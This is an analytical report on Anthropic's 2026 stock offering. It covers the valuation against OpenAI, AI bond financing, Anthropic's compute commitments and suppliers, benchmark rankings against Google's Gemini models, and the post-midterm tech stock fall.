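With partner sales counted in full for both companies, OpenAI's multiple is 18. Applied to Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, that gives a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. Using OpenAI's other multiple, 25, would give $1.7 trillion and make $1.5 trillion look cheap, but that calculation mixes two accounting methods. Even the consistent comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure is its third-quarter revenue times four, while OpenAI's is its pace at the end of the quarter. Anthropic's pace in September was probably somewhat higher than its quarterly average.

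On a like-for-like basis, OpenAI's round gave investors a reason to think Anthropic was asking for too much. Anthropic could argue that it deserved a higher multiple because its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 77%. The most recent months weakened that argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its growth had sped up after it released the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, just as Anthropic's was slowing.

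The round's smaller size is harder to interpret than its price. OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to a Reuters report that Dina cited. At the planned price range, Anthropic's offering would be worth $58 billion to $64 billion, about three times what OpenAI now sought. Buyers could also sell Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq, while OpenAI did not plan to list until 2027. Investors with a fixed amount to put into AI might have cut back on OpenAI to buy Anthropic. If so, the smaller round was a sign of demand for Anthropic's shares.

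The reports from October connect the smaller commitments to OpenAI's round with the fall in AI stocks, which suggests that investors were losing confidence. A general loss of confidence in AI would have hurt both companies, but by December Anthropic had sold its shares above the planned range while OpenAI's round was still open. The trouble with OpenAI's round was evidently at least partly specific to OpenAI.

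Their worry about OpenAI's future need for capital did extend to Anthropic. OpenAI had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers in July, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cited, compared with Anthropic's $895 billion.

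## Borrowing for AI data centers and Anthropic's spending commitments

Many of the suppliers building computing capacity for Anthropic use borrowed money, so the cost of credit mattered to anyone considering Anthropic's shares. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and develop sites. If that financing became scarce or expensive, the capacity could arrive late or never, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

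### A record year for bonds

The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported in *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录 AI支出激增推动企业加大举债* (2026) that, by 26 October 2026, borrowers around the world had raised more than $300 billion that year for AI through high-grade debt, which rating agencies judge unlikely to default. That was almost three times as much as in all of 2025. Sales of US high-grade corporate bonds for all purposes were about to reach $1.76 trillion, just above the record set in 2020, when companies borrowed to get through the pandemic. The AI debt equals about 17% of that total, but AI's share of US sales is smaller because the $300 billion includes bonds sold outside the US.

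Amazon was the largest corporate borrower in the US and Alphabet the second largest, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from 29 October. Alphabet had raised close to $60 billion by mid-May, in currencies from Swiss francs to yen, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026). By late October, companies had made nine US bond sales of at least $25 billion each. Eight were by technology companies, and the other was by Skydance, to pay for an acquisition.

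Totals for AI debt depend heavily on what is counted. Cloud and data center companies had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, including junk bonds, more than six times as much as a year earlier. In late November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reported a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. The $300 billion figure in Bloomberg's May headline probably reflects a broader definition or a longer period than the October figure, since Morgan Stanley counted only $236 billion of AI-related debt in the first five months of the year, according to Zawya (2026).

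### Why profitable companies borrow

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly with cash from their operations. The five largest borrowers among them sold an average of $28 billion of US bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, then $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures in *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion*. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported that by June 2026, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year to use up all their operating cash. That would leave nothing for dividends or acquisitions, so the companies increasingly borrowed.

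Heavy borrowing raises the cost of more borrowing. Funds that buy bonds usually limit how much they hold from one company or industry. As they approach those limits, a borrower has to offer a higher yield, the yearly return on the price paid, to attract other buyers. Older bonds then lose value. A ten-year bond that pays $5 a year on $100 is worth $100 when similar new bonds also pay $5. If new ones pay $6, its price falls to about $93, so that a buyer would also earn 6%. Investors who have just taken such a loss may ask for a higher yield on the next bond sale.

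One extra percentage point of interest on $300 billion costs $3 billion a year, or $30 billion over ten years. The increase applies only to new debt, because companies keep paying the old rate on fixed-rate bonds they have already sold. Even if Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft paid the full $3 billion, it would be only about 0.4% of their combined planned capital spending for 2026.

A higher interest rate matters far more to a developer that builds almost entirely with debt. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data center and expects to earn $700 million a year in rent after running costs. At 6.2% interest, it pays $620 million a year and keeps $80 million before repaying any of the loan. At 7.2%, it pays $720 million and loses $20 million a year, so it has no reason to build.

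### What lenders demanded in October

In the spring, investors still demanded little extra yield over government bonds, and the hyperscalers' cash and low debt reassured them, according to Energy Connects' *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw*. By October, some investors had stopped buying and others wanted more compensation. US data center developers were paying as much as 7.2% on high-grade project bonds, according to 董. That was about two percentage points above the ten-year US government bond yield that month, though the bonds may have different maturities.

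Investors also sold the bonds of junk-rated CoreWeave because they were worried about its growing debt. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply. Besides AI, the causes included high oil prices, a selloff in French government bonds, and a rise in some US government yields to their highest level since 2002.

High-grade AI debt issued in 2026 had reached a little over $300 billion by late October, slightly behind the pace of Morgan Stanley's $400 billion forecast for the year, so the amount should not have surprised anyone. Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, nevertheless reported complaints from credit strategists that companies gave too little warning of their sales. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, called the October trouble a short-term problem of absorbing supply and expected AI investment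 to continue through 2027. Morgan Stanley expected a busy November for new bonds, which suggests that companies could still borrow if they paid enough.

### Whether bonds took money from the offering

Prior (2026) suggested in *AI Debt Surge Threatens To Crowd Out Stock Market* that AI bonds might draw money away from shares. Some investors do choose between the two, including pension funds, state investment funds and wealthy families. But many large bond buyers, such as insurers, need steady income and could put little into a new stock anyway. Anthropic's offering was also equal to only about 1% of the $6.61 trillion that companies, banks and governments had raised from bonds by late October.

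Other companies' share sales competed with Anthropic's offering more directly than their borrowing did, because borrowing left investors more money to buy shares. In late October Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a record share offering, according to Radar Digital, more than Anthropic planned to raise.

Higher bond yields also tend to lower share prices, because investors who can earn more on bonds expect a higher return from shares too, and so pay less today for profits in the distant future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $46 now to someone who wants 8% a year, and about $42 to someone who wants 9%. That one-point rise in the required return lowers the value by 9%. Most of Anthropic's expected profits lie years ahead, so higher yields could explain part of the fall in its expected valuation from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but probably not most of it.

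### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

By any of these counts, Anthropic's spending commitments are larger than all the AI debt sold in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. On 10 November it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). These commitments are not debt in the usual sense, because they are mostly for services that suppliers haven't delivered yet.

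According to the 2 November figures, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of its remaining commitments fall due between 2031 and 2045.

The table shows the four largest cloud suppliers. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX total comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the notice period in an early version of the SpaceX contract.

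| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only after a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
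| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side could end the May contract on 90 days' notice |

Together these come to almost $400 billion. Much of the remainder is for leases. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic rents the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and might keep scarce capacity for themselves.

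About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain because it falls under contracts that a party can terminate, or that take effect only if a supplier first obtains financing, a site or official permits. Those contracts account for only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments, which would cover less than four months of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX. So either the later SpaceX deals removed the 90-day exit or Anthropic doesn't count the SpaceX payments in this category.

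Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which are not included in its total. Most of that is probably for additional Google chips from 2028 to 2031, which Sean estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including these agreements would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Earlier totals were lower because Anthropic left the figure blank in its October filing, and reporters had to add up the contracts themselves. On 26 October, Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, including the additional Google chips. The same day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, added leases and arrived at as much as $750 billion. Reports of about $800 billion most likely rounded a similar sum. Anthropic also signed or enlarged some contracts during October. For example, its minimum payment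 to Google rose by $6.8 billion between the two filings.

### How suppliers depend on Anthropic

A supplier can borrow more easily when it has a signed contract with a large customer, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from. One special-purpose company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging what appears to be the same debt, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The lenders rely on Anthropic's rent for repayment, and on Broadcom's guarantee if the rent stops.

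Broadcom also lends to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay its equipment rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt each quarter, so after three years it would owe about $1.31 billion on a $1 billion note. If this arrangement is separate from the guarantee, Broadcom could have up to $71 billion at stake, and it would recover most of that only if Anthropic or other customers kept paying for the chips.

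Amazon and Google release some of the money they have agreed to invest in Anthropic only when it reaches certain milestones, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic grew too slowly to meet those targets, it could lose expected funding at the same time as its sales were disappointing.

Doubts about Anthropic could therefore hurt its suppliers and, in turn, Anthropic itself. Lenders worried about its revenue would charge higher interest to the developers that build data centers for it. Some developers would then delay or cancel projects, leaving Anthropic with less capacity to sell and slower growth, which would confirm the lenders' worry. Suppliers can also benefit from their ties to Anthropic. Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day Anthropic published its S-1 and revealed the size of their dealings.

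No supplier had failed because of Anthropic by early November, and the largest, Amazon, could withstand losing it as a customer. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the $578 billion in signed orders held by Amazon's cloud business at the end of September. Losing those payments would hurt Amazon's growth, but it could still repay its bonds from its profitable retail and cloud business. A developer with a single data center and one main tenant has no comparable income to fall back on if that tenant stops paying.

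### Whether Anthropic can pay

Kahn described one reason for worry, which is that Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it, while most of its customers pay only for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay this way. As of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, but it would need far more of these contracts to match its obligations.

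Computing also became more expensive relative to sales, partly because of the costly short-term contracts. Anthropic brought in about $2.07 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third.

Anthropic looks able to meet its spending commitments over the next year. The payments due in that period are about four times its third-quarter revenue, and its cash, short-term investments and unused credit cover them twice over, without counting money from the offering. Anthropic also generally pays as suppliers deliver, so if a data center is late, the payments for it are due later too.

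After that, Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends on revenue growth. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. That is about 60% of the roughly $195 billion in revenue it projected for 2028, and almost the same share that it spent on computing in the third quarter. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter instead of the 15% needed to reach that projection, the commitments would take 83% of 2028 revenue. At 5% growth, they would exceed revenue, although Anthropic might escape some of the conditional contracts.

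At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows the demand. Ordering too little would lose it customers to competitors, and ordering too much might leave it unable to pay. He said the company therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. But Anthropic signed its large contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX in 2026, when its revenue was growing much faster than it was by the autumn.

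## Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and the ranking of AI models

Anthropic can pay for this computing power only if customers keep choosing its models. On 28 October 2026, two days after Anthropic published its S-1, Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model. The same day Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models from many developers, ranked it one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had been first.

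*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of the model, described it as the company's strongest. Google first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). It opened the model to other businesses and consumers on 10 November, when it published *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

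### A lead of one point

The table shows how the two models compared in late October, mostly from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | high | max |
| Intelligence Index | 59 | 58 |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 62 |
| Standard price per million tokens read | $4 | $4 |
| Standard price per million tokens written | $20 | $20 |
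| Tokens written per test task | 123,000 | 173,000 |
| Cost per test task | $7.76 | $10.04 |

The two models had the same standard prices, but Carbon cost $2.28 (23%) less per task. It wrote 50,000 fewer tokens, which saved $1.00. Most of the remaining saving probably came from reading less text during the task, which is also billed. Google charged half its standard price until 30 November, which would cut the cost per task to about $3.88.

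Carbon was slow. It generated about 57 tokens a second and took about 36 minutes per test task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The September listing in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* does not include a speed for Anthropic's model.

The effort setting, which controls roughly how long a model reasons before it answers, affects the score far more than the choice between these two models does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at 98 cents per task. Customers who pick a lower setting to save money therefore get much weaker performance than the ranking shows.

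Artificial Analysis announced both scores as whole numbers, without a margin of error. Rounding alone could put the real gap anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called the win narrow in its headline.

### How Artificial Analysis builds the index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The table follows Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

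| Test | Weight | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Complete office projects and produce the files |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Automate work in online business software |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Answer questions about long documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Change the code of real open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Complete tasks through a computer's command line |
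| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | Carry out scientific research tasks |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | Answer factual questions without making things up |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions |

Some of these tests are small, so a few tasks can decide a close ranking. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, so solving five more adds about one point to a model's index score. Artificial Analysis runs that test three times to reduce the effect of luck, but runs four of the nine tests only once.

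Carbon owed its lead to one component of the index, AA-Omniscience, which measures how many questions a model answers correctly (10% of the index) and how well it avoids hallucination (5%). The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Carbon answered 58 of 100 questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 11%, so it got about 5 of the other 42 wrong and declined to answer the rest. Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, and its published scores imply that it got about 65 questions right and 17 wrong. Opus 5.5 gained about 0.7 index points on Carbon for its greater knowledge but lost almost 2 for being less cautious. Without the hallucination component, it would very probably have stayed first.

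Caution is an advantage, but its value depends on the customer. A lawyer who asks about precedents may mind invented answers more than missing ones. A programmer who tests all their code will catch many of the mistakes anyway.

Carbon was weaker in two kinds of work that businesses pay for. It was three points behind Opus 5.5 on the separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models together with the tools programmers use them in. On AA-Briefcase, Carbon was rated 1,609 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, was rated 1,812. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale that gap means the higher-rated model wins about three in four comparisons.

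The choice of tests also changes over time. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and gave more weight to tests with secret questions, which developers can't train their models to pass. It introduced the current set of tests, version 5, on 27 October, a day before Carbon took the lead. About 60% of the new index depends on secret questions or answers. Lambert argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that AI developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about designing meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

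The change to version 5 widened the gap between the leading model and the best "open weights" model from 3 points to 12. Anyone can download and run an open weights model. If new tests can move a gap by nine points, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The wider gap was good news for Anthropic, because some analysts blamed its slower growth partly on cheap open models. Those models are apparently much weaker on harder work, though many customers may not need help with such work.

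The index covers mainly English text. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately, and reports price and speed outside the main score. A company choosing a supplier also has to consider these, how often the service fails, and what the supplier does with customers' data.

### How long each lead lasted

24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked first with 66 points on an older version of the index. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which took first place with 58 points on a revised and evidently harder version. Carbon passed Opus 5.5 on 28 October.

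Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its score of 65 at its highest setting, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, put Anthropic back in first place. By 18 November, when Anthropic set the price of its shares, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61. Carbon was one point behind Neon. Its score had risen from 59 to 60, probably because Artificial Analysis had slightly revised the index.

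Carbon's lead over Anthropic's released models lasted 12 days, from 28 October to 9 November, and most customers couldn't use Carbon during that time. When Google opened it to everyone on 10 November, Anthropic had been selling a higher-scoring model for a day. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have lost many sales directly because of the ranking.

### The best model and the one most customers need

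Fable 5.2's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 5.5's, at $8 per million read and $40 per million written, and it uses more of them. At its highest setting, a test task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54, more than two and a half times as much as with Opus 5.5. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work.

Between 22 September and 9 November, Opus 5.5 was both Anthropic's highest-ranked model and its recommended one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, and its tokens cost 60% less than Fable 5.1's. Carbon therefore beat the best model Anthropic then sold to the general public. Investors can infer from Fable 5.2's return to first place that Anthropic can still build the strongest model, but they can infer less about its sales, because many customers won't pay Fable 5.2's price for a few more points.

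OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had already scored 55 in late October at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 cost. If customers had cared only about buying a nearly top-ranked model at a low price, Sol would have been a bigger threat to Anthropic than Carbon.

### Whether customers follow the ranking

Customers can switch AI models more easily than most business software. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and some products now switch models for them. In October GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, released Copilot Fusion, which divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A GitHub customer can therefore send less work to Anthropic without deciding to leave. Artificial Analysis found that Copilot Fusion scored two points below Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's own coding tool and cost half as much per task.

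Google can also pay for new models with income from its advertising and cloud businesses, while Anthropic needs outside investors. In July, 9to5Google (2026) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's first priority in allocating its AI chips was what it needed to compete at the frontier. Anthropic rents the same kind of chips from Google, so it might have to wait in a shortage. But Google also owns part of Anthropic and is one of its major suppliers, so it has a reason not to want Anthropic to fail.

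A higher score still doesn't guarantee that customers will be happy with a model. In the blog post *Two Hours of Carbon*, the software developer paddo (2026) tested Carbon on real programming problems the day after its general release. Carbon fixed the problem cleanly in 17 of 20 runs, the best result paddo had recorded, though its previous version had done almost as well with 16 clean runs. But each fix took about 30 minutes, and four sessions running at once used up the limit on a $99.99-a-month subscription in two hours. Four fixes stopped before they were finished. This is one developer's experience, but it shows why a programmer might prefer a faster model with a slightly lower score.

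The evidence suggests that customers who switched models during 2026 did so mostly because of price. Ramp's payment data and Blodget's argument both concern a move to cheaper models, and neither measures how many customers left Claude for Gemini. Mowshowitz, however, connected slower growth to customers' dislike of several Claude models. Complaints from daily users are a better warning of lost sales than a one-point difference in an average of nine tests.

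### What a lost lead could cost

If a rival took first place for two weeks and Anthropic lost a tenth of its sales during that time, the loss would be about $260 million at the third quarter's pace. That is less than 0.02% of a $1.5 trillion valuation. If the customers then came back, investors would have little reason to care.

A lasting effect on growth would be much more serious. If competition lowered Anthropic's growth from 15% to 14% a quarter, its revenue in 2028 would be about $184 billion instead of $196 billion. A valuation based on that revenue would fall by about 6.5%, or almost $100 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. So a single lost ranking matters only if it is an early sign that Anthropic will find it harder to keep customers or maintain prices.

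Google's progress gave investors some reason to think so. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in the index, and Google's best was eight points behind the leader. Carbon closed that gap the next day. Neon followed three weeks later and was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks. It was also faster than Carbon and cheaper at standard prices.

By 18 November Google had caught up in coding as well. Neon scored 59 on the Coding Agent Index with Google's coding tool, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58 with Anthropic's. A task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2. A one-point lead matters as little as it did in October, but a customer who can get the same result for about half the price has a good reason to switch or to ask Anthropic for a discount.

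Anthropic was already cutting its prices before Carbon appeared. Opus 5.5's tokens cost 20% less than Opus 5's, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Because the new model also needs fewer tokens, Anthropic says that typical work costs about 40% less. Customers who switched from Opus 5 would therefore have to do two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn as much revenue from them. They may well do so, since a cheaper and better model is useful for more things. Anthropic also uses less computing power on a task that needs fewer tokens. Still, if competition forces a company to keep lowering its prices, it can lose revenue even if it keeps its customers.

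Investors were already discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion, 13 days before Google announced Carbon, so the ranking can't explain the drop. Carbon's first place also did not prevent a record one-day fall in Alphabet's shares, which came the day after the announcement and followed the company's quarterly results.

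## The midterm elections and the stock market fall of 5 November

AI stocks had been falling for four weeks when Americans voted in the midterm elections on 3 November. The Nasdaq 100 had entered a correction the day before, according to *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026). The results made investors also worry that states and towns would keep companies from building data centers.

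### What voters decided on 3 November

The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. By midday on 4 November, projections gave them 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, a gain of seven, according to ABC News' *Dow surges 1,000 points as Democrats take control of Congress* (2026). They also won several governorships and at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers. State and local governments control most of the permits, zoning and tax breaks that a data center needs, so the state results are more directly relevant to construction than the new Congress is.

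Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers. They voted in favor of limits on 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and local control. The table shows the 27 measures they approved.

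| What the measure does | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Bans data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Bans some of them, such as large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Pauses development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Sets zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Requires voters to approve certain projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Requires financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
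| States opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois |

Grove City's Issue 28 applies to any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The Janesville measure applies to a single site, and only if the project costs more than $450 million.

Voters also rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Seven were non-binding statements of support. Four would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, one would have allowed data centers on a piece of land in Boulder City, Nevada, and one would have upheld the terms for Ashville, Ohio, to negotiate with the developer EdgeConneX. The exception among the 41 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centers and some other projects.

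Nine of the 40 results have no legal force. The other 31 change local rules or block something a developer wanted, but only in particular places. More than half of the 41 votes took place in Ohio and none in Texas. A developer that one town turns away can look for land in another.

The data center limits that investors feared most did not exist yet. Texas had elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on a temporary data center moratorium and an end to some tax incentives. Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were investing heavily in data centers there, according to *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report carried by KSL. But Hinojosa had not taken office, and Republicans kept the Texas Senate, whose votes she would need to change tax law.

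Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium. It would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which the Democrats don't have. Trump wrote on Truth Social that he fully supported "Super Intelligence", his administration's term for the technology, and promised to work with states that welcome it. A national ban during his term is therefore very unlikely, and the main risk to construction comes from the states.

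### The rally of 4 November

Investors at first welcomed the results. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose 1,569.40 points, or 3%, to 53,356.12, according to EconoTimes' *Dow Rallies 3% After Democrats Secure Majorities in Congress* (2026). Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief* attributed the rally to the end of uncertainty about the election.

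Oil was another reason. Investors expected the Democrats to press Trump to end the war with Iran, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell below $95 a barrel, as PBS News reported in *U.S. stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points* (2026). Cheaper oil lowers inflation, which gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, less reason to raise interest rates.

Chipmakers and companies that build data centers fell even on this good day. Amazon, Meta and Google rose strongly because some investors thought limits on construction would leave them with more cash and higher profits.

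### The fall of 5 November

The next day the Nasdaq Composite lost 1,421 points, or 5.5%, and closed 11.9% below its record of 6 October. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, from 28,437.17 to 26,629.81, leaving it 14.7% below its 6 October level. Shares of energy companies, utilities and makers of household staples were still rising in the morning, according to *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points* (Conlon, Leask and colleagues, 2026). By the close, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 had fallen.

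The next table compares the two days after the vote. The levels for 3 November, and some for 4 November, are calculated from the reported changes.

| Index | 3 November | 4 November | 5 November | Change over both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 51,787 | 53,356 | 51,523 | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | 7,569 | 7,688 | 7,353 | −2.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 25,371 | 25,736 | 24,315 | −4.2% |

The two-day change is a fairer measure of how investors judged the election than either day alone. Over the two days, the Dow barely moved, while the Nasdaq Composite lost about as much as it had in some weeks of October.

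Losses varied widely between companies. Most of the closing figures below come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Memory chips | −22.3% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −17.5% |
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | −17% |
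| Nebius | Renting out AI computing power | −15% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI computing power | −10% |
| Broadcom | Chip design | −10% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −9.3% |
| Meta | Social media | −4.0% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −3.6% |
| Alphabet | Search and cloud computing | −2.2% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | −2.2% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | −1.5% |

Nvidia's value had fallen from nearly $6 trillion in early October to about $4.4 trillion. SpaceX, one of the companies investors had compared with Anthropic, lost 9%.

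Lenders grew more worried too. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured, or about $1.27 million for $10 million of debt. A company whose debt is that expensive to insure can hardly borrow to build more data centers, even if local voters approve them.

### How much value disappeared

Reporters agreed on the percentages but not on the dollar amounts. Ehsan (2026), in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*, put the Nasdaq 100's loss at $2.3 trillion, as did the Chinese business news outlet 界面 in *纳斯达克100指数收跌6.5%，市值蒸发2.3万亿美元，AI产业链遭重挫* (2026). The Straits Times gave $2.5 trillion for the same index, while KSL gave that figure for the Nasdaq Composite.

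Every company in the Nasdaq 100 is also in the Composite. That afternoon, falling stocks on the Nasdaq outnumbered rising ones by more than five to one, so the Composite's companies almost certainly lost more in total than the Nasdaq 100's did. Both indexes could have lost $2.5 trillion only if the Composite's thousands of smaller companies lost almost nothing.

The figures are consistent if the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.3 trillion and the Composite $2.5 trillion. Dividing each loss by the index's percentage fall gives starting values of about $36 trillion and $45 trillion. The Composite's smaller companies, those outside the Nasdaq 100, would then have been worth about $9 trillion and lost about 2%, which is plausible on a day when investors mainly sold large technology stocks. The calculation is rough because the Nasdaq 100 limits the weight of its largest members.

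*How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* (Stevenson, 2026) gives a third figure, a loss of nearly $3 trillion for the S&P 500, which includes many large companies that trade on other exchanges. The three losses overlap, so they can't be added together. Each includes Nvidia's $450 billion loss.

The fall on 5 November was very probably the largest one-day dollar loss ever for companies on the Nasdaq, but far from the largest in percentage terms. The Nasdaq Composite fell by a larger percentage on a day in April 2025, as did the Nasdaq 100 in March 2020. On Black Monday, 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell about 20%. The same percentage fall in November 2026 would have reduced the market value of its companies by almost $14 trillion.

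Record dollar losses are more likely when companies are worth more than ever. A loss of $2.3 trillion is 6.4% of $36 trillion, but it would have been 26% if the same companies had been worth $9 trillion. Percentages are also more useful for judging a new stock. The same percentage fall as the Nasdaq 100's that day would take about $95 billion off the $1.5 trillion valuation under discussion for Anthropic.

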